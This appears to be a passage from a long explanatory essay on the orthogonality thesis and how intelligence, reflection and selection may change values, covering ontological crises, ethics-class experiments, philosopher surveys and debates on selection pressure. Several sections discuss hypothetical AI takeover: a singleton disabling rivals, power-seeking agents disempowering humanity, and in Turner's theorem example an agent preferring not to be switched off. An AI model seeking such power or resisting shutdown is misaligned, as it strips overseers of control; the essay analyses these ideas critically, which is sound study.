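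There is little experimental evidence. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* mentions two tests. A daemon appeared in a very simple system, but in a more realistic one it disappeared or was disappearing. These tests show that a takeover isn't inevitable, but they involved much weaker systems than those Taylor worries about.

Even common takeovers don't necessarily count against strong orthogonality, though they would if some goals were harder to protect than others. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to preserve equal liberty are equally likely to lose control to one of their parts, the danger doesn't depend on the goal. The part that takes over might also have a fixed goal of its own. But for people who want to preserve equal liberty, it hardly matters whether their machine's goal changed or one of its parts took over.

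### Three degrees or sixty

Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", which is almost diagonal. The reader who proposed an immune system suspected the angle is more like 60 degrees.

We can picture intelligence and values as two arrows, and split the values arrow into a part along the intelligence arrow and a part at right angles to it. If Taylor is right and the angle between the arrows is 3 degrees, the part at right angles is only about 5% as long as the whole values arrow, and knowing how intelligent a mind is would tell us most of what there is to know about its values. If the reader is right and the angle is 60 degrees, that part is about 87% as long as the whole. Minds of equal intelligence could then still want very different things, and people would have much more influence over what their successors care about.

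Taylor admits it is unclear what question her guess answers, and leaves this as an open problem. One difficulty is that an angle in the arrow picture can't show how much minds still disagree after their values have changed. Her four arguments mostly suggest that values will change, but they don't show that minds will nearly agree. Her own case against diagonality gives some reason to think they won't, since ideal rationality leaves both utilities and untestable beliefs open.

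Another critic thought that a theory of obliqueness was meaningless unless it could specify the angle, meaning how far intelligence and values are from being independent. The critic compared this to general relativity, in which the three dimensions of space aren't exactly at right angles, but people calculating the path of a cannonball can safely ignore the difference. The critic thought that people discussing how to give AI the right goals could likewise treat intelligence and values as independent. But physicists can calculate how little the curvature of space affects a cannonball, while nobody has agreed on what to measure in a mind to make a similar calculation.

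## How new knowledge and reflection alter values, 2011–2026

Nobody can calculate how far a gain in intelligence would change a mind's values, but we can work through particular cases. A mind may learn that the things it cares about don't exist as it had imagined them, or notice on reflection that it has been treating similar things differently. Taylor's three remaining arguments for obliqueness concern such changes, and one depends on a problem that researchers have studied with an agent in a corridor.

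### A corridor with an extra place

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc asked what an agent should do when its goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that it has abandoned. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its programmers gave it the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which they defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly separate objects. It can't tell which states of the world it wants until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new theory.

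Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people want a room to be warm, and a sensor reading is only a proxy for warmth that the agent might tamper with.

He proposes a pair of maps instead. One takes each state in the new model to the states it resembles in the old model, and the other goes back. The match may be uncertain, so the maps give probabilities. The agent can then reuse its old utilities:

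utility of a new state = sum of (probability that it matches an old state × utility of that old state).

De Blanc looks for maps that let each model approximate the other's predictions. He translates a state in the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the models' predictions of what the agent will see should also agree. A computer then searches for the maps with the smallest total error. If an outcome is certain and the translated prediction gives it probability *p*, the error is ln(1/*p*), which is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 0.69 when *p* is one half.

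In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched them like this:

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor |
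|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. However, the maps are imperfect. In the new model, a step right from the second place leads to the middle, but if the agent predicts that step using the old model, it gives the middle a probability of only 28% and the fourth place 72%.

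The agent would have had more trouble if it had wanted to stand third from the left. In the old corridor, that place was also next to the right end, but in the new one the two are different places. De Blanc's maps would give the place next to the right end a utility of 1 and the third from the left about 0.5. The agent would therefore stand next to the right end, although nothing in either model shows that this is what it had really wanted.

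The result also depends on how the designer measures error and weighs errors about movement against errors about sight. The search found several solutions that no small change would improve. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and hopes others will find something better. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for usually picking examples in which it is fairly obvious what humans would want. It is fairly obvious for the agent that wants to reach the right end, but not for the agent that wants the third place.

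### Spare change and souls

In 2012 the computer scientist Wei Dai applied the problem to people. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around the house and whose model of the world consists of coins, furniture, pets and people. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains only particles.

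Dai thinks people have a model much like the robot's old one. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and dumb matter, and we treat pain as a label attached to a person rather than a pattern of particles. When we learn physics, we keep this model and use the new formulas only where they help. A doctor can know how nerves work and still see a patient in pain. Dai thinks this approach is clever, because nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubts it will keep working if people can copy themselves in huge numbers or merge.

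*Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because a world of people and matter is the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. A reader objected that someone who derived every duty from God's wishes would have no duties left. Dai doubted that anyone's values work like that, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. Saffin may support Dai's view. He had profited from Adam's labour, and if he had stopped believing that God fixed people's ranks, he might well have found another reason for keeping Adam.

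Personal survival is a harder case. Suppose a woman wants her soul to live on, but then studies neuroscience and comes to believe that her memories and character depend entirely on her brain. She now believes she has a living body, memories and a stream of experience, but no soul. In ordinary life she doesn't have to decide which of the three she cares about, because they stay together, as the third place and the place next to the end did in the short corridor. A machine that destroyed her body and built an exact copy from new matter would separate them.

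*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports how 1,785 professional philosophers answered this question in late 2020. About 35% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive such a machine, and 40% thought the person would die. For replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, 28% chose survival and 54% death. These philosophers mostly agree about what the machines would do, so more knowledge of physics or the brain is unlikely to end the disagreement. Some of them would say there is a fact about survival that the others have missed. If there is no such fact, the woman has to choose what to care about without guidance from her old wish.

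Dai took seriously the possibility that human values have no principled translation, which might make nihilism reasonable. He also hoped that somebody would find a general method for translating values between any two ontologies, which could solve many moral problems at once. One reader described a milder outcome, in which he was depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning, then noticed that he still cared about things. He had thought his motives depended on believing that the universe had meaning, but they did not.

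### When the old plan doesn't fit

Taylor's argument from ontology begins with the fact that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic accounts of the world. If they express their values in terms of those accounts, intelligence will affect their values. Translating values into a new account would be harmless if it only added detail, but scientific revolutions also change the structure of the old account. They are like discovering that a house has extra rooms and that its doors lead to different places. The old plan must be bent to fit the new one, and Taylor calls this bending a *warp*.

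Suppose you want two friends to open their presents at exactly the same moment. In Isaac Newton's physics, all observers would agree on whether they did, but in Albert Einstein's, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. On Earth the difference is far too small to notice. But if the friends are on opposite sides of the galaxy, 100,000 light-years apart, two observers moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to each other could disagree by ten years about the time between the two openings. You would have to decide which observer's clock to use, and you had no view about that when you formed the wish.

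We could choose the translation that distorts the old value least by some measure, which is roughly what de Blanc did. Taylor replied that the choice of measure looks more like a preference than something rationality can settle. If she is right, every translation adds a preference that the original value didn't contain. Dai answered that the failure of existing methods is very weak evidence that no good one exists, which seems fair given how few people have worked on the problem.

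Many values also seem to need no translation. A reader of Dai's essay remarked that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Physicists can still define temperature in quantum mechanics, so de Blanc's agent could probably redefine its goals in a new model of the world too. Taylor expects paperclips to matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and to seem unnatural to much more intelligent ones, but a machine might keep caring about an unnatural category, as people care about birthdays.

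Unusual cases would matter more for a very powerful machine than they do for us. Office workers don't need to know whether a molecule-sized bent wire counts as a paperclip. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would have to settle that first, because tiny clips would take far fewer resources to make. Similarly, the meaning of equal liberty is fairly clear when each person has one body and one lifetime, but in a civilisation of copied and merged minds it would depend mostly on cases we have never had to settle.

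William Gillis goes further in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), arguing that an AI able to gain power very quickly would have to be open to changes in its own values. It would need to do pioneering science, such as solving protein folding or modelling human minds. He thinks an AI rigid enough to keep wanting only paperclips couldn't question its view of the world deeply enough to do that science, so people would probably see it growing and be able to destroy it. Gillis accepts that this leaves many other kinds of dangerous AI.

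This isn't reassuring, because scientific and moral open-mindedness often don't occur together. A physicist can abandon Newton's theory for Einstein's without loving her children any less. Programs have become very good at predicting the structure of proteins without any change in their objectives. Gillis would need to show that radical inquiry unsettles an agent's goal, not only its beliefs about how to achieve it.

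### Treating like cases alike

Taylor also argues that when people think, they notice *symmetries*, cases that are alike in every way that seems relevant, and adjust their values to treat those cases the same. She points out that several unintuitive moral views are more popular among people who have thought about them for a long time. A superintelligence would presumably notice many more symmetries than we do.

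Selfishness is a good example. Dai suggests that a person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" in their model of the world differently from everything else. Suppose a machine copies a selfish man exactly, and both men wake up in identical rooms. Any description of the original's body, memories and character also fits the copy. If the man used to care about whoever fitted that description, he now has to care about both. If he cares only about "this one", he has to accept that his preference depends only on which room he is in. Some people would find that silly and become less selfish, while others would be content with it.

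Someone who notices a symmetry can respond to it in more than one way. A person who loves her dog and eats pork may decide that pigs and dogs suffer in much the same way. She could then stop eating pork or decide that dogs matter less than she thought. Saffin noticed a likeness between slavery and seven-year servitude and concluded that both were fine. So this argument supports the claim that thinking changes values, but the values of minds that notice the same symmetry may still diverge.

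### No separate store of values

Taylor doubts that the brain keeps human values in a part that learning never changes, though they would be easier to preserve if it did. Brain regions influence each other in ways scientists don't fully understand, and what looks like a store of values may contain a lot of information about the world.

She compares it to deep Q-learning, a way of training AI in which a system learns one number for each action in each situation: the total reward it expects to follow. Suppose its number for pulling a lever is 5. The food that the lever delivers might be worth 10 and arrive half the time, or be worth 5 and arrive every time. The number is the same in both cases, and it will fall if the lever breaks, even if the system wants food as much as ever. If human likes and dislikes resemble these numbers, nobody can read off what people want apart from what they have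 learned to expect. (This is a physical version of Taylor's claim that beliefs and values are interchangeable.)

Language makes human values more complicated, because people come to value things partly by talking about them, and what they say changes as they learn. Someone may say one year that they are kind for selfish reasons, and the next that they look after themselves for the sake of others, while behaving in much the same way. Taylor concludes that any part of human values that reflection doesn't change probably fits only our ancestors' simple world of food, friends and status.

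She accepts that this doesn't rule out orthogonality for a superintelligence, which might have a much tidier mind. The difficulty is mainly for people who want to give a machine "human values", because there may be no definite set of values to give. But an untidy brain can still produce stable behaviour. People in nearly every society researchers have studied approve of helping kin and returning favours, though nobody has found where in the brain those values are.

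### Deeper values that approve the change

You could accept all three of Taylor's arguments and still think that people keep the deeper values they use to revise the others. The woman who gives up pork may always have believed that similar suffering deserves similar concern. She has changed her diet and her opinion of pigs, but she still holds that deeper value, which supports the change.

Another reader of Dai's essay proposed a way to use such values. A person who doesn't know how to translate something they care about can ask why they care about it, and keep asking until they reach something that is clear in the new account. If the agent that wanted the third place in the corridor wanted it because it was one step from a door at the right end, it should choose the fourth place in the longer corridor. The woman who wants her soul to survive may find that she mainly wants somebody who loves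 her children to go on raising them, in which case a copy of her might be enough.

This method is better than de Blanc's when an agent has further reasons, because it uses those reasons instead of an arbitrary measure of error. But the reasons eventually run out. If the woman simply wants to go on living, she can't decide whether to step into the machine by asking why. Her deeper values may also contain terms that need translating, such as "person" or "love". Taylor makes a similar complaint about coherent extrapolated volition, which she thinks assumes that this translation is easy and that there is one definite thing people would want.

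Deeper values can also be so broad that they are compatible with almost anything. Sewall and Saffin both wanted to do God's will, and both kept that value, but it didn't protect Adam. A deeper value preserves something important only if it rules out some changes. For example, a person might refuse any change they wouldn't accept after hearing the best arguments on both sides. That would exclude a pill with unknown side effects, but it wouldn't guarantee any particular conclusion about liberty.

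### A class on eating meat

Experiments can at least show whether moral arguments change what ordinary people think and do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer describe what they believe was the first controlled study of how normal university ethics teaching affects real behaviour. Singer, a philosopher famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet both expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. He had earlier found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating about as much of it.

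The researchers studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read an article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. The rest read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group then had a 50-minute discussion and could choose to watch a short film. Assignment was only partly random because, for practical and ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't fully control which students joined which discussion group.

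About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most drinks and small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect did not appear to fade over several weeks.

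Few students seem to have become vegetarian. Among those with enough receipts to judge, the researchers found only two clear vegetarians, and one of them had already bought no meat before the class. Most of the change came from many students eating slightly less meat. When the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, only 10% of each group chose a meal without meat, though students used just a third of the vouchers.

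The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was only −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the differences in purchases. This fits Taylor's picture of the brain fairly well, since the values people state and the ones they act on seem loosely connected. The receipts can't show whether anyone's final values changed. Some students may have always disliked cruelty and learned new facts about farms, while others may have thought eating meat was wrong for years and finally acted on that belief.

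Surprisingly, after reading that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while people die of poverty, people in the charity group were less inclined than those in the meat group to say they would avoid expensive luxuries. An argument can make people aware of a demand without making them more willing to meet it. The charity group may have resented the argument, or realised how much it asked of them.

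In the earlier study, vegetarians taught all the meat classes, so their example could have influenced the students as much as the reasoning did. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a study in which the instructors had varied diets and only half of the 730 students were shown the film. Agreement that factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not students saw the film. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, and didn't fall among students who hadn't taken the classes. The purchase data came from the receipts of only 113 of the students taught, and the pandemic stopped the researchers from checking the effect a year later.

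A short lesson can change behaviour, but the change may not last. Another study that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe followed 215 economics students at Occidental College, half of whom learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. Among those who had the lesson, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

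These experiments provide little evidence about whether reflection makes people converge. The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about eating it favour eating less, so they expected any change to go in one direction. A class on a question that divides philosophers more evenly might have made students' views diverge.

### What philosophers still disagree about

Professional philosophers have spent far more than 50 minutes on such questions, and they still disagree about the basis of ethics. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, which let people choose more than one view, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which focuses on good character; 32% towards deontology, which focuses on duties; and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. 48% thought it was permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and 45% thought it wasn't.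 Among specialists in normative ethics, 49% thought it wasn't, so their extra study may have made only a small difference.

Philosophers' views also seem to change slowly. Among people who answered their survey in both 2009 and 2020, Bourget and Chalmers found that most views had gained or lost less than 2 percentage points. But these are net figures, so if 100 people had switched to consequentialism and another 100 had abandoned it, the net change would have been zero.

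A survey like this exaggerates disagreement, because its designers chose questions that philosophers still argue about. They didn't ask whether slavery was wrong, presumably because hardly anyone would have said no. Still, large majorities agreed on some practical questions, with 75% considering capital punishment impermissible and 82% considering abortion in the first three months permissible.

Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of them worked in the same English-speaking tradition. Even so, people with similar training have reflected on ethics for decades without agreeing. This is evidence against the idea that a little more reflection will lead people to agree, as some readers of coherent extrapolated volition may hope. It is weaker evidence about minds far more intelligent than ours, which might settle the question or find better reasons to disagree.

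### Small steps or open options

In the comments under Taylor's 2024 essay, Dai argued that if superintelligent minds won't all end up with the same values, it is as important as ever to give them good ones. Taylor disagreed because she thinks people have less influence than Dai assumes, and that whatever values they pass on will be a translation that differs from the original. She also thinks it is impossible to build a superintelligence that shares the values humans have now.

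She therefore advises people to think about modest gains in intelligence, such as those they could get by using AI to help them reason. They should try to reduce value drift at each step and not expect their preferences to reach into a distant future with many changes of ontology. Her essay compares this to steering a boat in a strong current that mostly determines where you go, though you can still choose a course.

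Dai replied that he was uncertain about too many philosophical questions to give up on the distant future. If there is a general method for carrying values from one ontology to another, people alive today could lose a great deal by assuming there isn't one. He wanted a legitimate and trustworthy group to take control of the whole future so that humanity could keep its options open, though he said he should not be the one to do it. He would also accept other ways of keeping those options open, such as a pause in AI development.

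Taylor answered that past attempts to control the whole future mostly have a bad reputation. A communist might once have argued that world communism was the cautious choice because capitalism was likely enough to destroy human values. She also warned against *Pascal's mugging*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs every ordinary consideration. Another participant thought that people who had tried to keep humanity in control, without putting themselves in charge, had done rather well. Taylor replied that the industrialists he seemed to have in mind had shaped only part of the future, on a human timescale.

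A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that present values can survive any number of changes in ontology. A future that preserved them would be worth 100, and any other decent future 40. If a group could keep options open without risk, the expected value would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, compared with 40 if nobody tried. But if the group had a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny worth 0, the expected value would fall to 0.8 × 46 = 36.8. With these invented numbers, the attempt is worthwhile only if the risk of tyranny is below about 13%. Dai's uncertainty about philosophy is a reason to keep options open, but it isn't evidence about whether any group can be trusted to do so.

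Taylor's advice also assumes that intelligence will grow in steps small enough for people to examine, which may not happen. She has said that she expected advanced AI later than many of her former colleagues did, and her advice would be much less useful if machines overtook humans within a few years. Small losses can also add up. If each step preserved 95% of what a person cared about, 50 steps would preserve less than 8% of it. Taylor is willing to accept that, but someone who wants equal liberty to last may not be.

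A pause would avoid giving one group so much power, if governments could agree on it without creating a powerful new authority to enforce it. It would also give philosophers more time to look for the general method Dai hopes for. But people's values would keep changing during the pause, and those who eventually chose among the options might want different things from the people who had kept them open.

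## The selection argument for intelligence as a final goal, 2025–2026

Jessica Taylor expects growing intelligence to change values in ways that still differ from mind to mind. In 2025 and 2026, some writers revived Nick Land's view that the change has a single direction. The main example is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace. He argues that when minds compete and improve themselves, those that want intelligence for its own sake have an advantage.

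He doesn't expect the winners to be kind. He accepts that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it, and that no argument could persuade every possible mind to be good. But he thinks a superintelligence would be very unlikely to keep wanting something as trivial as paperclips.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Lumpenspace accepts *logical orthogonality*, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. But he rejects *empirical orthogonality*, the claim that arbitrary, narrow goals would still be a plausible result after realistic training, self-modification and competition. He thinks predictions of disaster usually depend on this second claim.

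Logical orthogonality is roughly the weak thesis. Empirical orthogonality is not the same as the strong thesis, although the essay's title suggests it is. The strong thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, is only about whether some goals make an intelligent machine harder to build. If an engineer who fully understood intelligence could build a paperclip maximiser as easily as any other equally capable machine, the strong thesis would be true, even if every such maximiser later lost to its rivals. A commenter made this objection and added that competition obviously favours some goals over others.

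Taylor replied that people often use the orthogonality thesis to draw conclusions about what is likely. If someone suggests that a superintelligence would want something more interesting than paperclips, others cite the thesis as though it ruled this out. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes this confusion. In one online poll of 16 people, 14 took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. So empirical orthogonality is worth discussing, but it should have a separate name from the thesis.

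It is also the more important claim for someone who wants equal liberty to last, because even if a powerful mind could care about liberty, that would matter little if such minds always lost. Lumpenspace's argument would count against equal liberty as a final goal almost as much as against paperclips, unless free societies are better at becoming intelligent.

### Why intelligence would win

Intelligence helps in many surroundings, because a mind can work out new solutions when conditions change, while a claw or a shell helps an animal only in particular ones. Lumpenspace therefore thinks that selection favours intelligence more and more, and he follows Land in thinking that useful means become final goals. A machine that fills the solar system with paperclips has stopped improving, so he expects better machines to overrun it.

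An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, also starts from selection but says that our underlying goal is to spread our genes. Lumpenspace replies to this kind of view that evolution selects whatever works locally, not replication in the abstract. That is true, but what works locally is whatever helps a creature leave more copies, so selection would stop favouring extra intelligence if it no longer helped.

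Lumpenspace also uses humans as evidence. He says our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and that an alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't guess that its builders descended from creatures selected to find food and mates. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. But the physicists wanted to learn about particles, which isn't the same as wanting to be more intelligent. He also admits that people still care a lot about dinner and flirting.

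The biggest problem for Lumpenspace's argument, as for Land's, is that a paperclip machine can pursue intelligence as a means. Lumpenspace accepts this but replies that selection also tests whether a mind's motives hold up as it reflects and learns. His argument therefore works only if keeping a narrow goal creates a lasting disadvantage that a mind wanting intelligence for its own sake can avoid.

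### What a narrow goal costs

Lumpenspace lists five things that a paperclip machine would have to do:

1. Learn enough science, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals.
2. Keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its ontology changes.
3. Go on wanting paperclips after learning that it got this goal by accident.
4. Refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
5. Defend itself against rivals that pursue general ability directly.

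The first and last give it no special disadvantage, because a machine that wants intelligence must also learn physics and defend itself.

The third assumes that a clever machine would be troubled by its goal's origin. Lumpenspace thinks a machine that understood enough to conquer everything would have to notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that it could notice this and not care. People know their values came from evolution and care about them anyway.

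The second disadvantage is more plausible. Physics has no category for paperclips, so the machine would have to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as one, and this takes computing power. But it could store its old definition and leave most of the work until it was ready to make paperclips, as Carl Shulman's Eudaimonians postpone creating happy people. Its rival has a similar problem, because "intelligence" needs a definition too. A mind could become better at proving theorems, predicting the weather or understanding other minds, and if it can't do everything at once, it has to decide which of these it wants most.

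Refusing useful changes could also put the machine at a disadvantage. If a new design would help it compete but make it care less about paperclips, it would refuse, and a rival without that goal might accept. However, a mind that wants intelligence for its own sake must also refuse some useful changes, such as becoming simpler in order to spread faster. Only a mind with no fixed goal could accept every change that helped it compete.

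*Orthogonality is expensive* reports an argument by a writer called Beren that complete generality takes too many resources to be practical, because specialised systems can reuse what they have learned about recurring patterns. This is a reason not to expect machines that can pursue every goal equally well. But a machine with one permanent goal doesn't need that flexibility, so specialising might reduce the resources it needs to keep that goal.

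Lumpenspace doesn't estimate how much a narrow goal slows growth, but his argument depends on the size of that effect. In the Sabbath example, a growth gap of 1 percentage point a year took about 920 years to reverse the two groups' shares. A gap of one part in a trillion a year would take about 9 trillion years, more than 600 times the age of the universe.

### The same forecast as a warning

In 2025 another writer used Land's name for superintelligence, Pythia, to describe a similar future, and was horrified by it. In this version, the winners want power, meaning the ability to steer the future towards whatever they prefer. Agents that devote anything to other goals lose to agents that devote everything to gaining power, until no other value remains. The writer expects that everyone on Earth would die and that the machines would then use up the sun.

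Lumpenspace doesn't promise that humans would survive either, but he is much more hopeful about what would replace them. He concedes that the exact human values of the twenty-first century are fragile, but doubts that value in general is as fragile, because other kinds of minds might also produce understanding and beauty.

His own selection argument makes this hard to believe. Competition severe enough to remove a love of paperclips should also remove a love of beauty, unless beauty is useful. Some understanding would survive because it helps minds compete, but little curiosity about useless things would. If competition is mild enough for minds to keep such interests, it may also be mild enough for them to keep equal liberty.

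The more worried writer also thinks we might avoid Pythia. A powerful system with good values could be *metastable*, meaning that it would stay as it was for a very long time even though a more stable state exists, as a diamond does at room temperature. It could check whether its values had drifted and, if so, restore an earlier copy of itself. The writer hopes such a system could make its chance of failure tiny over the lifetime of the universe, but thinks current AI training methods are far too imprecise to produce one.

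### Ants and locusts

One commenter on Lumpenspace's essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Simple programs might do even better, because they could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful tricks from one another much more reliably than animals can through their genes. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might then outcompete a few highly intelligent ones.

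Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may be true, but a species can survive selection without ruling. Ants have survived for a very long time without evolving a love of intelligence, so his argument can apply only where simple competitors have no niche left.

Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. In the past, smarter creatures sometimes gained access to new sources of energy, as humans did with coal and oil, but there may not always be another source to find. Once technology is as good as physics allows, the best competitor might be something like Shulman's Locusts, with just enough intelligence to spread and consume.

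Others replied that the most intelligent species on Earth already controls most of its resources. Taylor thought that different levels of intelligence would coexist, and that a civilisation fighting for space would need good strategy as well as many probes. These are good reasons to expect some very intelligent minds, but they don't show that those minds would want intelligence for its own sake, since a general can study strategy to win a war.

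### Winning once

A machine with a narrow goal might gain a large enough lead to disable every rival and become a singleton before selection could remove its goal. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux. He replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it didn't fully understand, all of which require intelligence.

In the comments, he gave Rome and the British Empire as examples of powers that dominated their own worlds for a time. He thinks a singleton would similarly have to keep becoming more capable, or it would decay and its parts would start competing again. The writer who fears Pythia also worries about competition between a singleton's parts.

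But the singleton could want intelligence only to protect its paperclips. A machine might also be able to copy its values exactly, whereas the empires had no way to do this with their rulers' values. One commenter noted that the largest organisations seem to control a growing share of Earth's resources, so a stable singleton might exist before anyone settles space. It might meet similar conditions wherever it went and have little reason to change.

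### When goals and beliefs evolve together

Selection can link intelligence to values without making every mind want intelligence. A researcher argued in 2026 for separating two kinds of goal. A *revealed goal* is one an observer attributes to something because of what it reliably does. In this sense, even a growing ice crystal has the goal of spreading its own structure. An *internal goal* is one an agent represents in its own picture of the world.

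An agent's internal goals depend on what it can understand. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid places that are too hot, but it can't want a good job. Selection therefore shapes beliefs and internal goals together. Animals evolved hunger, fear and affection, along with enough understanding of their surroundings to act on these feelings, but they don't set out to spread their genes.

The researcher concluded that this refutes the orthogonality thesis, but the worm falls under Bostrom's exception for very simple minds. Even a superintelligence must be smaller than the world it lives in, so some concepts may be too large for it to represent. However, human minds can represent both paperclips and equal liberty, so this limit doesn't suggest that a superintelligence would lose either concept.

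The researcher is optimistic because training is also a kind of selection. If we understood how it shapes goals and beliefs, we could predict which goals an AI was likely to have. As a simple example, a commenter suggested that an agent whose whole world consisted of repeated games in which cooperation is beneficial might come to value cooperation. If so, different environments would produce different values, and selection would have no single end point. But the science needed to predict these values mostly doesn't exist yet, and the researcher is asking people to develop it.

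Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives a more detailed account in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a *vicarious selector*, something inside an organism that rejects a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. Evolution has added many such selectors, from pain and thirst to fear and social norms. They often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this makes animals more adaptable, because one selector can restrain another.

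His account undermines the claim that competition leads to a single final goal. On Earth, our only example, billions of years of selection have given the most intelligent species a large and untidy collection of values. If Lumpenspace replies that humans are only an early stage, he can't also use them as strong evidence for where the process ends.

Heylighen also argues that a mind devoted to one goal couldn't work in the real world. Like Taylor, he starts from the fact that no mind can consider every possibility, a difficulty he calls the *frame problem*. In his example, a chess game of 60 turns with about 30 possible moves per turn allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. He thinks that values solve the problem by directing attention to what matters, and that a paperclip machine without a rich set of values couldn't tell which possibilities matter.

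Chess is a strange example, because chess programs beat every human while pursuing only victory. They use rules of thumb to judge which positions are promising. A paperclip machine could likewise have thousands of rules of thumb and only one final goal. Heylighen would reply that such rules don't work as well in an open world, where nobody can list everything that might happen. That may make such a machine hard to build, but it doesn't show that each useful rule must become a final value.

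He doubts that AI will want to dominate anyone, because people select it for usefulness rather than ability to survive. On his own theory, that reason holds only while people do the selecting. If AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for computing power, selection could give them the kinds of drives it gave animals.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Selection arguments are easier to believe if mathematicians have already proved that almost all intelligent agents seek power. David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, from June 2026, that they haven't proved anything strong enough to show that AI threatens humanity. He separates three claims:

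- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue it.
- Many would pursue so much of it that they would permanently disempower humanity.

None of these implies the next. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He concentrates on a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between a fixed set of states and receives a reward in each one. They define power as

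power of a state = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (best achievable total reward − reward for the current state).

The average covers all the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So a state is powerful if an agent there can do well whatever it turns out to want.

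Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options usually have at least as much power as states with fewer, and that keeping options open is usually the best move. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or settle permanently in one of two rooms. The three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in some order. Switching off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent prefers to stay on.

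Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even remove options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with. An agent whose only goal is to save whales would also seek power in the theorem's sense, by putting itself in a good position to save them.

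Thorstad's second objection replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. It might count sheep in a slightly different way in each state. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are still two rooms, a Dreamland state ranks first in 98% of the possible orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and we could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But if we think an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't infer what it will want from the number of states.

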